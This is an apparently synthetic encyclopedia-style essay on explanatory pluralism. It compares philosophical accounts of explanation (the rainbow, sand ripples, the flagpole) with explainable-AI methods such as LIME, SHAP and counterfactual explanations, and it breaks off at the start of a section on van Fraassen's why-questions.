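# Pluralism about explanation: choosing between explanations of the same phenomenon, in science and in explainable AI

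## What is an explanation, and what do explanation methods for AI produce?

Pluralism about explanation is the view, in the philosophy of science, that there are several kinds of good explanation. A stronger version is that the same phenomenon can have more than one. Opponents of pluralism, called monists, think that a single feature makes every explanation explanatory. There is a similar dispute in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), a field of computer science whose researchers build techniques for explaining AI models and their outputs. They have built many techniques, which produce quite different things. Pluralists about XAI think that no technique is best for every purpose and that people should choose one that suits their explanatory problem.

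An explanation, as the term is used here, answers a why-question. Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) distinguishes "why?" from "what?", and philosophers still use this distinction. For example, a bird guidebook may describe a species accurately without explaining anything about it (*20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the *explanandum* and whatever explains it the *explanans*. If a window shattered because a rock hit it, the shattering is the explanandum and the rock's impact is the explanans. Ross's *Explanation in Biology* (2025) adds a third component, the dependency relation that connects the two. Philosophers disagree mainly about what can serve as an explanans and how it must be connected to the explanandum.

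### The main philosophical accounts

For Hempel and Oppenheim, the connection is **derivation from laws**. An explanation is a valid deductive argument with true premises and the fact to be explained as its conclusion. At least one premise must be a law of nature, and the conclusion must not follow without it. For example, an astronomer can derive where Mars will be next year from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. On this account, the derivation explains Mars's position by showing that it was to be expected.

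The best-known difficulty concerns a flagpole. Suppose the pole is 10 metres high and the sun stands 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow is 10 / tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres, long. That looks like a good explanation of the shadow's length. But the same law also lets us derive the pole's height from the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun. This second argument is just as valid and its premises are just as true, yet hardly anyone would accept that the shadow explains the height of the pole. Explanation has a direction, and derivation from laws does not supply it. Derivation from laws also fails to exclude irrelevant facts. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a man, John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so it follows that Jones will not, but the pills don't explain this because he wouldn't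 become pregnant without them either.

Salmon's first remedy was **statistical relevance**. Within a population A, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B if it changes the probability of B, that is, if P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A). The pills are therefore irrelevant, since a man's probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them. To explain why a patient recovered quickly from a strep infection, we divide the patients by every factor that changes the probability of quick recovery (say, whether they took penicillin and whether their strain resists it) until no further division makes a difference. The explanation then consists of the overall probability, the probability in each group, and the group to which this patient belongs. The probability need not be high. If only 20% of treated patients with a non-resistant strain recover quickly, the same information explains both why one of them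 recovered quickly and why another did not, a consequence Salmon accepted. A more serious problem is that different causal structures can produce the same probabilities. For example, if Y causes both X and Z, the probabilities can be the same as if X caused Y and Y caused Z.

In a **causal explanation**, the causes themselves explain the phenomenon. The pole explains the shadow, and not the reverse, because the pole causes the shadow. A **mechanistic explanation** is a more demanding kind of causal explanation that describes the parts of a system, what each does, and how their organisation produces the phenomenon. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, use the history of scurvy to illustrate what a mechanism adds. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cure the disease, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why.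 Boiling the juice or storing it in copper had weakened it. The failures made sense only after chemists had identified vitamin C. Later researchers worked out its role in the body's production of collagen. Causal accounts also have a problem with relevance. A struck billiard ball carries away a chalk mark as well as momentum, and tracing the ball's path does not by itself show which of the two explains where it goes next.

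A **functional explanation** accounts for something by what it does in a larger system. For example, people have lungs because lungs supply the blood with oxygen. Writers on computational models also use the word more loosely. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) use "functionalist" for the view that a model can explain a phenomenon by describing it in fine detail and predicting it accurately, without any commitment about the underlying mechanism.

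The last of the main accounts is **unification**, which Philip Kitcher worked out in most detail. On this view, science explains by deriving as many phenomena as possible from as few and as strict patterns of argument as possible. Kitcher uses this to argue that a flagpole's shadow does not explain its height. We already explain the sizes of poles, mountains and organisms by how they came about and what has happened to them since. A pattern that derives sizes from shadows would add no new conclusions, and it could not replace the old pattern, because many things cast no suitable shadow. Eric Barnes objected that we can use Newtonian mechanics to derive the planets' present motions from their future ones as economically as we derive their future motions from their present ones, yet we do not ordinarily think that the future explains the present.

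Other candidates include Bas van Fraassen's theory, which makes context part of an explanation, and the mathematical explanations that Ross discusses, such as those of why cicadas have life cycles of a prime number of years. Each of the five accounts works well for one case and badly for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the classic theories were monist in aspiration, each aiming at one model for every science, although their different strengths might suggest a division of labour.

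### One rainbow, two explanations

Schuster and Boge take the question of why there is a rainbow in the sky and observe that a derivation from laws and a causal-mechanistic account would answer it differently. The derivation, which Plus Magazine's *Maths behind the rainbow* sets out in full, begins with a ray of sunlight that meets a spherical raindrop at an angle α to the perpendicular and continues inside at an angle β. Snell's law relates the two:

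sin α / sin β = n

Here n is the refractive index of water, the speed of light in a vacuum divided by its speed in water. The ray turns by α − β on entering, by 180° − 2β on reflecting off the back of the drop, and by α − β again on leaving. The total is

D = 180° + 2α − 4β

This total is smallest when cos α = √((n² − 1)/3). Rays that enter near that angle all leave in almost the same direction, so the light is concentrated there. For red light, with n = 1.33, the minimum is about 137.5°, which puts the red arc 42.5° from the point directly opposite the sun. For violet light, with n = 1.34, the arc is 41.1° from that point. The observer therefore sees an arc with red on the outside and violet on the inside.

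The mechanistic explanation instead describes the light's path through the drops. Sunlight slows down as it enters a drop, which bends it, and violet slows and bends slightly more than red. Some of the light bounces off the back of the drop and bends again on its way out, so the colours leave in slightly different directions. Red therefore reaches the eye from one set of drops and violet from another set a little lower in the sky.

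The two answers use the same physics and don't contradict each other, but they are useful for different things. Only the derivation yields 42.5°. Like the flagpole derivation, it can also be run backwards. From an arc at 42.5° one can calculate that n is 1.33, but the width of the bow does not explain how fast light travels in water. The mechanistic account goes only from cause to effect.

Either answer may also explain one thing well and be useless for explaining a closely related one. Casselman (2009), in *The Mathematics of Rainbows*, recounts that Descartes worked out roughly why a rainbow appears where it does but admitted that he could not explain its colours. Newton supplied the missing fact that each colour has its own refractive index. The theory still could not explain the faint extra bands that sometimes appear inside the violet arc, and George Airy needed the wave theory of light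 to account for those.

### What XAI methods return

For present purposes, an AI model is a function that a computer has learned from examples. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, writes it as F: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs, such as photographs of animals, and Y is the set of possible outputs, such as the labels "cat" and "dog". During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to bring its outputs as close as possible to the correct answers in the training data. Developers then test the model on examples not used in training. Räz distinguishes the function F, which is just the pattern of outputs for inputs, from the model that computes it. Someone can know a good deal about the function while knowing very little about the model.

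A complete description of a large model would be perfectly *faithful*, meaning that it would correctly reflect what the model does, but it would include far too many parameters for anyone to take in. XAI methods therefore simplify, in different ways. A bank, for example, might use a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan.

A **saliency map** is a picture that shows which parts of an image mattered most for the label a model gave it, with the most important areas brightest. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), each pixel's brightness comes from the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label such as "cat" would change if that pixel changed slightly.

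In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced **LIME**, which replaces the model with a simpler one that holds only near a single case. According to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), the software samples inputs close to that case, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a linear model with few features to the results. LIME treats the features with the largest coefficients as the important ones. For a loan applicant, it would try many slightly different applicants and might show that, among similar applicants, income raises the estimate strongly and existing debt lowers it.

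**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. In *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) the players are the input features, and what they share out is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

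Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The formula gives the average change in expected output when i becomes known, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

Suppose the bank's model uses two features, income and debt. The average estimate is 0.50 and this applicant's is 0.80. The expected estimate is 0.70 given only her income and 0.55 given only her debts. Income therefore adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.225. Debt adds 0.05 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.075. The two Shapley values add up to 0.30, the amount by which her estimate exceeds the average.

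Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on this idea. They proved that, among explanations that add up contributions feature by feature, only one has three desirable properties. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists these as local accuracy (the contributions add up to the output), missingness (an absent feature contributes zero) and consistency (if a feature comes to matter more to the model, its contribution does not shrink). The result assumes that an explanation is a sum of contributions, and does not show that such a sum is what the applicant wanted to know. Exact calculation is also impractical for large inputs, since 20 features form more than a million groups, so the software has to approximate.

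LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps are forms of *feature attribution*, which divides an output among the features of the input. If the bank refuses an applicant with input x, so that F(x) = 0, a **counterfactual explanation** instead gives an input x′ close to x for which F(x′) = 1. The explanation might be that the bank would have granted the loan if her income had been 3,000 euros higher. Someone has to decide what "close" means, so Räz makes the measure of distance part of the question.

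None of these methods requires examining how the model arrives at its output, although saliency maps do need access to its gradients. Researchers in **mechanistic interpretability** study the parts of a neural network and try to establish what each one contributes, for instance by switching a part off and seeing how the output changes. This gives them a partial account of how the network works, which is the closest thing in XAI to what philosophers mean by a mechanism.

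### One output, the whole model, or the world

A method may explain a single output, which is a *local* explanation, or the model's behaviour as a whole, which is a *global* one. "Why did the bank refuse this applicant?" calls for a local explanation, and "How does the bank's model treat debt?" for a global one. Saliency maps, LIME, counterfactual explanations and Shapley values in the form given above are all local. Local explanations can also be combined to give a picture of the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a way to do this by selecting representative predictions with their explanations, though the quality of the picture depends on which predictions are selected.

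Boge and Mosig quote two computer scientists who disagree about whether the explanandum lies in the model. Cynthia Rudin takes explanation in this field to mean "an understanding of how a model works", as opposed to how the world works. Zachary Lipton holds that an interpretation "may prove informative even without shedding light on a model's inner workings", because the real aim might be to explore structure in the data. Boge and Mosig accommodate both views by distinguishing a narrow sense of XAI, which covers only the model, from a broad sense, which also covers the world the data came from.

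Particle physicists trained a neural network to tell signals from background noise and wanted to know whether it had learned certain physical quantities from the raw data. One group added those quantities to the training data, and performance hardly improved. Another group statistically removed the information about them, and performance fell sharply. The network had evidently been relying on these quantities. The physicists had learned which information in the data mattered for the task, but not how the network extracted or stored it.

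The distinction matters just as much for the bank. A perfectly faithful explanation might show that the model lowers its estimate for applicants from a certain district. That would explain the refusals but not why people fail to repay loans, which is a different explanandum. The district may merely be correlated with low wages, or the pattern may be an accident of the bank's records.

There are several kinds of explanation, a larger number of methods, and more than one thing to explain. This makes it easy to confuse the question of whether several explanations of the same thing can all be correct with the question of whether a given explanation is correct. Even if several explanations can all be correct, the output of any particular method may still be wrong. Both questions bear on how someone with a model and a puzzling output should choose between tools.

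## Can one phenomenon have more than one good explanation?

The two accounts of the rainbow are compatible, but they may not explain the same thing. The derivation arguably explains why the arc is where it is, and the mechanism explains how the colours separate. Whether this matters depends on which version of pluralism is meant. In the weaker version, which Bokulich (2018) calls **type I pluralism** in *Searching for Noncausal Explanations in a Sea of Causes*, different phenomena call for different kinds of explanation. For example, an evolutionary biologist may explain by unifying many cases, and a molecular biologist by describing a mechanism. The stronger version, **type II pluralism**, allows several scientifically acceptable explanations of a single phenomenon. A derivation from laws and a mechanism might both explain a particular river's shape while citing different factors.

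Few philosophers now object to type I pluralism, apart from those who think that every explanation cites causes. Type II is more controversial, because it implies that a phenomenon with a complete causal explanation can also have another explanation. For a long time, both sides in the debate about causes assumed that it could not. Defenders of non-causal explanation looked for phenomena that had no causal explanation, mainly in mathematics and quantum physics, and their opponents thought they had answered an example once they found a causal explanation for it.

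Bokulich suspects that people resist type II pluralism partly because they confuse causing with explaining. Some philosophers, such as Carl Craver, hold that explanations are the things in the world that produce a phenomenon. On this view, a baseball can itself be the explanation of a broken window. Since the window broke only once, from one set of causes, there is little room for a second explanation. Bokulich thinks instead that an explanation is a representation somebody constructs, and people can represent the same events in more than one way, so type II pluralism is possible. To show that it is true, she gives an actual phenomenon with two good explanations, taken from the study of wind-blown sand.

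### Two explanations of sand ripples

Wind blowing over dry sand forms ripples within minutes, usually a few centimetres apart. They do not grow into dunes, which take years to form, but they often cover the surface of a dune. The puzzle is why the crests settle into roughly even spacing.

In 1941 Ralph Bagnold proposed that this distance is the length of a sand grain's hop. In this movement, called saltation, the wind lifts a grain, carries it along and drops it, and the grain bounces up again. Bagnold calculated the average hop length and found that it closely matched the spacing of real ripples. But ripples begin close together and spread out as they grow, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed hop length.

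Robert Anderson's model of 1987 shifted attention to the grains that the hopping ones knock loose. Each landing splashes other grains out of the bed, and these creep forward a short way and stop (this is called reptation). Anderson simplified heavily. In the model all grains are identical, the hopping grains all come down at the same angle and never stop hopping, and their only role is to supply energy. The splashed grains do not splash others in turn. The flow of sand past a point x is then

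Q(x) = Q₀ + q_ej cot α ∫₀^∞ [z(x) − z(x − a)] p(a) da

Here Q₀ is the expected total flow of hopping and splashed grains across the bed, q_ej is the rate at which impacts eject sand, and α is the angle at which the hopping grains come down. The height of the bed at x is z(x), a is the distance a splashed grain travels, and p(a) da is the probability that this distance lies between a and a + da.

A splashed grain that travels a distance a and passes x must have started somewhere between x − a and x. If the bed is higher at x than at x − a, that stretch of sand on the whole faces the wind and catches more of the slanting impacts. More grains therefore leave it, and the flow at x is larger. The integral averages this effect over all splash lengths. An uneven bed therefore changes the flow, which reshapes the bed because sand piles up wherever more of it arrives than leaves.

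To find the spacing, Anderson calculated how fast small waves of different lengths would grow on the bed. With realistic distributions of splash lengths, the fastest-growing wavelength is about six times the mean splash length. If splashed grains travel half a centimetre on average, ripples about 3 centimetres apart should outgrow the rest. The spacing comes from where the flow of splashed sand bunches up and thins out, so no grain has to travel from one crest to the next. The predictions agree reasonably well with observations in nature and in wind tunnels, including how the spacing changes with mean splash length.

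Brad Werner and Gary Kocurek's 1999 model describes ripples by their crest lines rather than their grains. On a newly rippled surface the crest lines are short and broken, and Werner and Kocurek call the breaks and other flaws in the pattern defects. The loose end of a crest tapers and contains less sand than a full ripple, so it moves downwind about three times as fast. It catches up with the crest ahead and joins it in a Y shape, and then the downwind branch of the Y breaks off and moves on. To someone watching, a single defect seems to pass through one ripple after another. It loses a little length at each crossing and drifts slowly sideways. Eventually it either joins a loose end facing the other way to form an unbroken crest, or reaches the edge of the field and runs out of sand.

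If a field of area A has crests of total length L, the mean spacing is λ = A/L, so the ripples move further apart as crest length disappears. Let N be the number of pairs of opposite loose ends and ρ = N/L their density. Ripples move at a speed γ/λ, where γ is the flow of sand multiplied by the ratio of a ripple's spacing to its height. Defects move c times as fast, with c about 3, so they gain on the ripples at a speed of (c − 1)γ/λ. The distance to the next ripple is λ, which means that each defect makes (c − 1)γ/λ² crossings per unit of time. It loses a length l₀ at each one. Since every pair has two loose ends, the spacing grows at the rate

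dλ/dt = 2(c − 1) γ l₀ ρ / λ

A second equation gives the rate at which ρ falls as defects meet or reach the edge. At first there are many defects and the ripples are close together, so the spacing widens quickly. As the defects disappear, ρ approaches zero and the spacing levels off. This model also produces realistic values for the spacing.

Bokulich counts Anderson's model as a causal explanation, even though it is highly mathematical, leaves out a great deal and idealises the rest, because its equations still represent, in simplified form, the grains and impacts that produce the ripples. She argues that Werner and Kocurek's model does not represent the causes at all, mainly because it applies equally well to ripples on dunes and on the seabed. Bagnold had already remarked that the two kinds of ripple look just alike although the mechanism cannot be the same. Water is so much denser than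 air that hopping grains land too feebly to splash others, and the current moves the grains directly, so Anderson's model does not apply under water. If Werner and Kocurek's model represented splashing grains, Bokulich argues, it could not also explain ripples that form without splashing.

Under her general definition, an explanation is non-causal if its model is "decoupled" from the different mechanisms that could produce the phenomenon, so that it represents none of them. Leaving out causal detail is not enough, since causal explanations do that all the time. But the outcome need not be mathematically unavoidable, as it is in Marc Lange's best-known examples of mathematical explanation. In one of them, a parent cannot divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children, and no fact about the strawberries or the children could change that. The even spacing of sand is not mathematically unavoidable.

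The two models are useful for different questions. If conditions change so that splashed grains travel twice as far, Anderson's model implies that the favoured spacing doubles. We can't work this out from Werner and Kocurek's equations, which don't include the splash length. But their equations do imply that if someone smooths out most of the breaks in a young field of ripples, the spacing will widen more slowly. Anderson's equation has no term for breaks, so it can't be used to predict this effect. Only Werner and Kocurek's defect model explains why ripples in the desert and on the seabed end up looking alike.

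### Do the models explain the same thing?

An opponent of type II pluralism can use these differences to suggest that the two models seem to explain the same thing only because the question is vague. Lange, discussing the life cycles of cicadas, has warned that a causal explanation often lies close to a non-causal one and that people confuse the two unless they distinguish the explananda carefully. The same could be true of the ripples. Anderson calculated which small waves grow fastest, while Werner and Kocurek started with a field that already had crests and followed what became of them. One could conclude that Anderson explained how ripples get their first spacing and that Werner and Kocurek explained how they get from there to their final one. There would then be two phenomena with one explanation each, or a single explanation in two parts.

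Bokulich answers this objection by fixing one explanandum at the start (why ripples form an ordered pattern with a characteristic spacing) and pointing out that earth scientists accept both models as explanations of it. If we could declare a new explanandum whenever a second explanation turned up, type II pluralism would be false by definition. The objection therefore needs an independent way to tell when two why-questions are the same. Christopher Pincock proposes looking at the alternatives implied by each question.

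However, the models might be rivals on a more precise question, although Bokulich says they are not. Suppose we ask why the ripples on a patch of dry sand ended up 8 centimetres apart. Anderson's answer is based on how far grains splash. Werner and Kocurek wrote that their results cast doubt on "the widespread assumption" that spacing settles at a value characteristic of the wind and the movement of sand. In 2010 Kocurek and two colleagues presented the interaction of ripples as an alternative to the idea that the way grains travel causes the spacing. If the final spacing does not depend on the splash length, Anderson's model does not correctly explain it, however well it explains young ripples.

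The case for type II pluralism is stronger if we ask why the spacing is regular. Anderson's model shows how random grain impacts can favour one wavelength over the others. Werner and Kocurek's shows how the remaining irregularities eliminate one another. Both accounts can be true of the same patch of sand, and each explains why its ripples are evenly spaced rather than scattered haphazardly. The objection therefore succeeds against some versions of Bokulich's example, but not all.

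### Is every real explanation causal?

Other critics would accept that there is one explanandum but deny that either explanation of it is non-causal. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, argued that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. An explanation can give such information without naming a cause.

Skow develops the idea with two examples in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?* Suppose a window breaks, and only Huey, Dewey and Louie were near enough to have thrown a rock at it. Learning that Dewey did not throw one is already part of a causal explanation, because it narrows down the possible causes. Or suppose the water on a stove is at 80 degrees because the knob is turned half-way. We understand this better if we also know what temperature every other knob position would have produced. Skow therefore counts information as causal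 if it is about what causes, if any, an event had, or about what it would have taken for some alternative to happen instead.

Many supposedly non-causal explanations are causal by this standard. If someone explains that a meteor is travelling slower than light because no material thing can travel faster, they cite a law rather than a cause. But they still rule out some causal histories, such as one in which meteors naturally accelerate past the speed of light and something held this one back.

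Other examples fail simply because the proposed explanation is wrong. Lewis discussed a star that stops collapsing because any smaller state would violate the Pauli exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from being in the same quantum state. On this account, nothing causes the star to stop. Lewis thought the explanation was still causal, because we learn from it that the stopping had no cause. Philosophers had been debating what kind of explanation this was, but Skow points out that the physics is wrong. Smaller states are available, and the star stops when the outward pressure of its electrons balances gravity.

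Werner and Kocurek's model doesn't have that problem, but it fits Skow's definition. It gives us information about what it would have taken for the ripples to be closer together, namely that more of the crest length had survived. Skow also allows for general causal explanations, which may describe what the causal histories of many events have in common. In both air and water, defects overtake the ripples ahead of them and disappear. This is a problem for Bokulich, whose main evidence that the model is non-causal is that it covers both. Heat melts butter whether it comes from a flame or from the sun, and it is a cause in both cases. Her own description of the defects also sounds causal in places, as when she writes that they move faster than the ripples because there is less sand to move.

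Bokulich anticipates part of this. She thinks that each sort of ripple has a complete causal story, and her claim is only about what the model represents. She argues that splashing in air and the pull of a current in water are different types of process, so a model that covers both cannot be a less detailed description of either. This shows that Werner and Kocurek's explanation does not just restate Anderson's, but it does not show that theirs is free of causes, because the movement and merging of crests could itself be a causal process on a larger scale. Bokulich has a clearer case in quantum physics. Physicists explain certain bright streaks in the behaviour of quantum systems by referring to the orbits that particles would follow in classical mechanics. According to quantum mechanics these orbits do not exist, so they cannot cause the streaks.

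Skow's definition may also be too broad. *There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)* defends some of the old counterexamples on this ground. Elliott Sober had earlier complained that on such a view almost any fact is causal information. Even the length of a flagpole's shadow is information about whatever produced the pole, namely that it produced a pole able to cast that shadow. Skow replies that this does not narrow down the possible causes. Still, the claim that every explanation is causal becomes less informative as we count more kinds of information as causal.

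Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, holds a stricter view, on which the reasons why an event happened are its causes, except in cases where one fact holds in virtue of a more basic one. On this view, anything else that seems to explain the event instead explains why its causes are reasons. If a rock falls one metre and lands at 4.4 metres per second, the reason why it lands at that speed is that someone dropped it from that height. The law that relates speed to height, s = √(2gd), is the reason why the drop is a reason.

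Skow treats Ronald Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio in the same way. There are about as many men as women because, whenever one sex is rarer, parents who have more children of that sex tend to have more grandchildren. This pushes the ratio back towards equality from almost any starting point. Sober considered the explanation non-causal because it does not trace the population's actual history. Skow holds that the reason for today's ratio is that it was never extreme in the past, and that Fisher's argument shows why that is the reason. People accept the argument as an answer because a good response to a question often contains more than the answer. If Sally asks whether Caleb is coming to the party, "He's sick" is a good response, but the answer is "no".

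We could describe the ripples in these terms too. The earlier state of the sand and the wind would be the reasons for the even spacing, and Werner and Kocurek's equations would explain why they are reasons. This would change only which parts of a good response we call the explanation. The equations would be just as informative, and a geologist who ignored them would still understand the ripples less well.

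Lewis and Skow can also accept some type II pluralism. Most events have long and complicated causal histories, so two people can explain the same event by giving different information about its history. Someone who thinks that all explanations are causal can therefore agree that one phenomenon has several explanations. They reject only the further claim that these explanations can differ as deeply as Bokulich thinks.

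### Monism and the counterfactual theory

One kind of monist thinks that all explanations are causal. Reutlinger and Saatsi (2017), in *Scientific Explanation Beyond Causation*, reserve the word "monism" for a different view: that some explanations are non-causal, but the same feature makes both causal and non-causal explanations explanatory.

The most popular candidate for this feature is counterfactual dependence. According to Alexander Reutlinger's *Is There A Monist Theory of Causal and Noncausal Explanations?* (2016), every explanation shows how the phenomenon depends on what explains it. The statements in the explanation must be at least approximately true, and they must entail either that the phenomenon occurs or that it has some probability, which need not be high. The general statements among them must also support at least one claim that the phenomenon or its probability would have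 been different if certain conditions had been different. One of Reutlinger's examples is Leonhard Euler's explanation of why nobody could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its bridges exactly once. The explanation cites no causes, only the arrangement of the bridges, but with a different arrangement such a walk might have been possible.

Khalifa, Doble and Millson argue in *Counterfactuals and Explanatory Pluralism* that these conditions are too weak to exclude some things that are not explanations. Their example is a version of Moore's law on which the number of transistors on a computer chip is 2^((year − 1975)/1.5), which gives one transistor in 1975 and 1,024 in 1990. If the formula is approximately true, it meets all three conditions, because it entails the number for a given year and implies that the number would have been different in another year. Yet the date does not explain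 the number of transistors and is only correlated with whatever does.

Monists could exclude such cases using James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. It requires that we could in principle intervene on the supposed cause, which means changing it in a way that affects the outcome only through that cause. We cannot change the chips by changing the date, so Moore's law no longer counts as an explanation. But the requirement also excludes good explanations. For example, the intelligence of a group's members and the way they work together can explain how well the group solves problems, but removing the cleverest member changes the group itself directly, not something separate that then affects it. Relaxing the requirement lets bad explanations back in. Hot weather increases both ice cream sales and murders, and without the requirement the monist would have to say that the ice cream explains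 the murders. Monists could avoid both problems by using one set of rules for causal explanations and another for the rest, but that would hardly be monism.

Khalifa and colleagues have a second argument, which works even if every explanation supports some counterfactual. An explanation might do its job without the counterfactuals it happens to support. For comparison, human beings design all cars, but that is not what makes cars work, since a car designed by another intelligent species would carry people just as well.

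Khalifa and colleagues take an example from Lange. At every moment, some point on the equator has the same temperature as the point on the opposite side of the Earth. Let T(x) be the temperature at a point x, let x′ be the opposite point, and let D(x) = T(x) − T(x′). If x is warmer than x′, then D(x) is positive and D(x′) is negative. Temperature changes continuously from place to place, so D must be zero somewhere between x and x′, and there the two opposite temperatures are equal. This shows that there must be such a pair, whatever the weather. They think that it does so without showing how anything would have been different under other conditions. One could ask what would happen if temperature were not continuous, but that is physically impossible, and it is unclear whether a world with such different physics would even have an equator.

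This argument is not decisive, because we can see what continuity contributes without imagining a whole world with different physics. If one half of the equator were at 10 degrees and the other half at 20, with sudden jumps between them, no point would match its opposite. Khalifa and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply and answer that such a counterfactual, even if true, is not what shows that the pair must exist. They may be right, but then much depends on whether showing that something had to happen is an aim of explanation in its own right, and a monist can deny that it is.

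Their other example is more like the ripples. Fluids and magnets behave alike near certain critical temperatures, although their microscopic structures are very different. Physicists explain this by repeatedly grouping the parts of a system into larger units until the differences between materials drop out. This shows that certain features would have stayed the same if the microscopic details had been different, which is almost the opposite of showing what would have changed them. Monists reply that some features do make a difference, such as the number of spatial dimensions. Khalifa and colleagues accept that this may explain why the materials behave alike, but it does not explain why they have those features in common, which they think is a separate and legitimate question.

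They present all this as an invitation to further discussion, not a refutation. The scope of the counterfactual theory is also still disputed. Reutlinger, Colyvan and Krzyzanowska (2020) argue in *The Prospects for a Monist Theory of Non-Causal Explanation* that it can be extended to explanations in pure mathematics. Roski (2020), in *Metaphysical explanations and the counterfactual theory of explanation*, considers explanations in which one fact holds in virtue of another, a kind the theory seems unable to cover.

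### Unity without a common feature

Pincock has pointed out that pluralists face a difficulty of their own. It is unclear why we call all explanations by that name if they have nothing in common, and what is left of pluralism if they do. Rice and Rohwer (2021), in *How to Reconcile a Unified Account of Explanation with Explanatory Diversity*, respond that explanation is a **cluster concept**. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that games have no single feature in common, only a network of overlapping similarities, and Rice and Rohwer think the same of explanations. They compare seven kinds of explanation and list the features of each, such as citing causes, citing a law, making the phenomenon expected and giving information about counterfactual dependence. On their account, several combinations of these features are enough for an explanation, but no single feature is necessary for every explanation.

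Rice and Rohwer use an example to show that counterfactual dependence is not necessary for explanation. Julie throws a rock and breaks a classroom window, and a rock thrown by Michael arrives just afterwards. The teacher explains the broken window by saying that Julie threw a rock at it, but the window would have broken even without her throw. A monist can answer that it would not have broken if nobody had thrown anything. Rice and Rohwer accept this, but reply that the teacher wants to know whom to blame, and "someone threw a rock" would not tell her. They also argue that an explanation need not be true in every part. Physicists explain boiling by treating the liquid as having infinitely many particles, and without this false assumption the mathematics does not produce a sudden change of state.

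The proposal fits type II pluralism well. If different combinations of features are each enough, the same phenomenon may have several sufficient explanations, and Rice and Rohwer say that we need not declare any of them the "victor". It is less clear how they decide which features belong on the list. They concede that derivation from laws is not enough by itself and that unification may not be either, so the list needs revising as counterexamples appear. But if no common feature guides the revision, we seem to have only our judgements about particular cases to go on. Rice and Rohwer add that the features matter because scientists value such information, but scientists also value much information that explains nothing, including accurate measurements.

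Monists can also say that counterexamples to existing theories don't show that no theory could succeed. Shaheen (2017), in *Explanatory Pluralism and Philosophy of Language*, makes this point against Erik Weber, Jeroen Van Bouwel and Leen De Vreese, pluralists associated with Ghent. They had criticised monists such as Carl Hempel for making claims about what all scientists seek, and ought to seek, without interviewing a large sample of scientists or analysing their writings. Shaheen replies that Hempel made no such claims. Hempel said explicitly that he was not describing how scientists formulate their explanations. He wanted to replace a vague concept with a more precise one, and one can usually do that in several ways. Different laws may set the age of adulthood at 16, 18 or 21, but this does not give the word "adult" three meanings. Similarly, biologists and physicists need different precise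 versions of "explanation", but this does not show that they have different concepts.

Shaheen also argues that explanations in every field have a direction, which some pluralists deny. They point out that in a sealed container of gas, we can say that the pressure is what it is because of the temperature, and vice versa. Shaheen answers that we can assert both together only if "because" gives our grounds for believing something, as in "He likes her, because he brought her moss". The moss is how we know that he likes her, not what made him like her. This seems right, and it also fits the flagpole case. But sharing a direction does little to unify explanations. A pole's shadow has a direction of dependence too, and we still need to know which dependencies explain.

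### How a monist can accept type II pluralism

Shaheen argues against the view that no single theory covers all explanations. Whether one theory covers them all is a different question from how many explanations one phenomenon can have, and Reutlinger and Saatsi warn against confusing the two. A single theory of explanation could allow many explanations of the same phenomenon, just as a single standard for proofs allows many proofs of the same theorem. Every proof counts as one because its conclusion follows from its premises by valid steps, yet there are hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, some geometrical and some algebraic.

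A monist who holds the counterfactual theory can also accept both models as explanations of the regular spacing of ripples. Anderson's model shows how the spacing depends on how far grains splash, and Werner and Kocurek's shows how it depends on the number of breaks in the crests. Bokulich herself holds a view close to this monist's. On her account, a model explains by correctly capturing how the phenomenon depends on other things, so that we can work out what would have happened if those had been different. Khalifa and colleagues list her among the philosophers who treat such counterfactuals as the unifying feature of explanation.

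Bokulich says that type II pluralism presupposes type I, which she introduces as a reaction against philosophers who wanted a single account of all explanations. If type I pluralism means rejecting every such account, no monist can accept type II. But type II requires only that explanations take different forms and cite different factors, and monists like Reutlinger agree that they do. Conversely, a philosopher might have separate theories for causal and non-causal explanations and still think that each sufficiently precise question has only one right answer.

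Whichever view is right, each explanation still has to be correct. For Bokulich, there must be good evidence that a model captures the real dependencies, and a feeling of insight is not enough. Bagnold's theory of the ripples was simple and agreed well with the spacing he observed, but geologists gave it up because ripples do not grow the way it implies.

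## How does context settle which explanation is wanted?

When a phenomenon has several good explanations, which one to give seems to depend on context: who is asking, what they already know and what they want to do with the answer. Van Fraassen (1980) built a theory on this idea in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, taken from his book *The Scientific Image*. He thought that explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context, and that philosophers had gone wrong by leaving out the context. In his view, context matters because an explanation answers a why-question, and people can use the same words to ask different questions on different occasions.

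### The parts of a why-question

Suppose an engineer at a power station asks why a conductor is warped. On van Fraassen's theory her question has three parts, which we can write as

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

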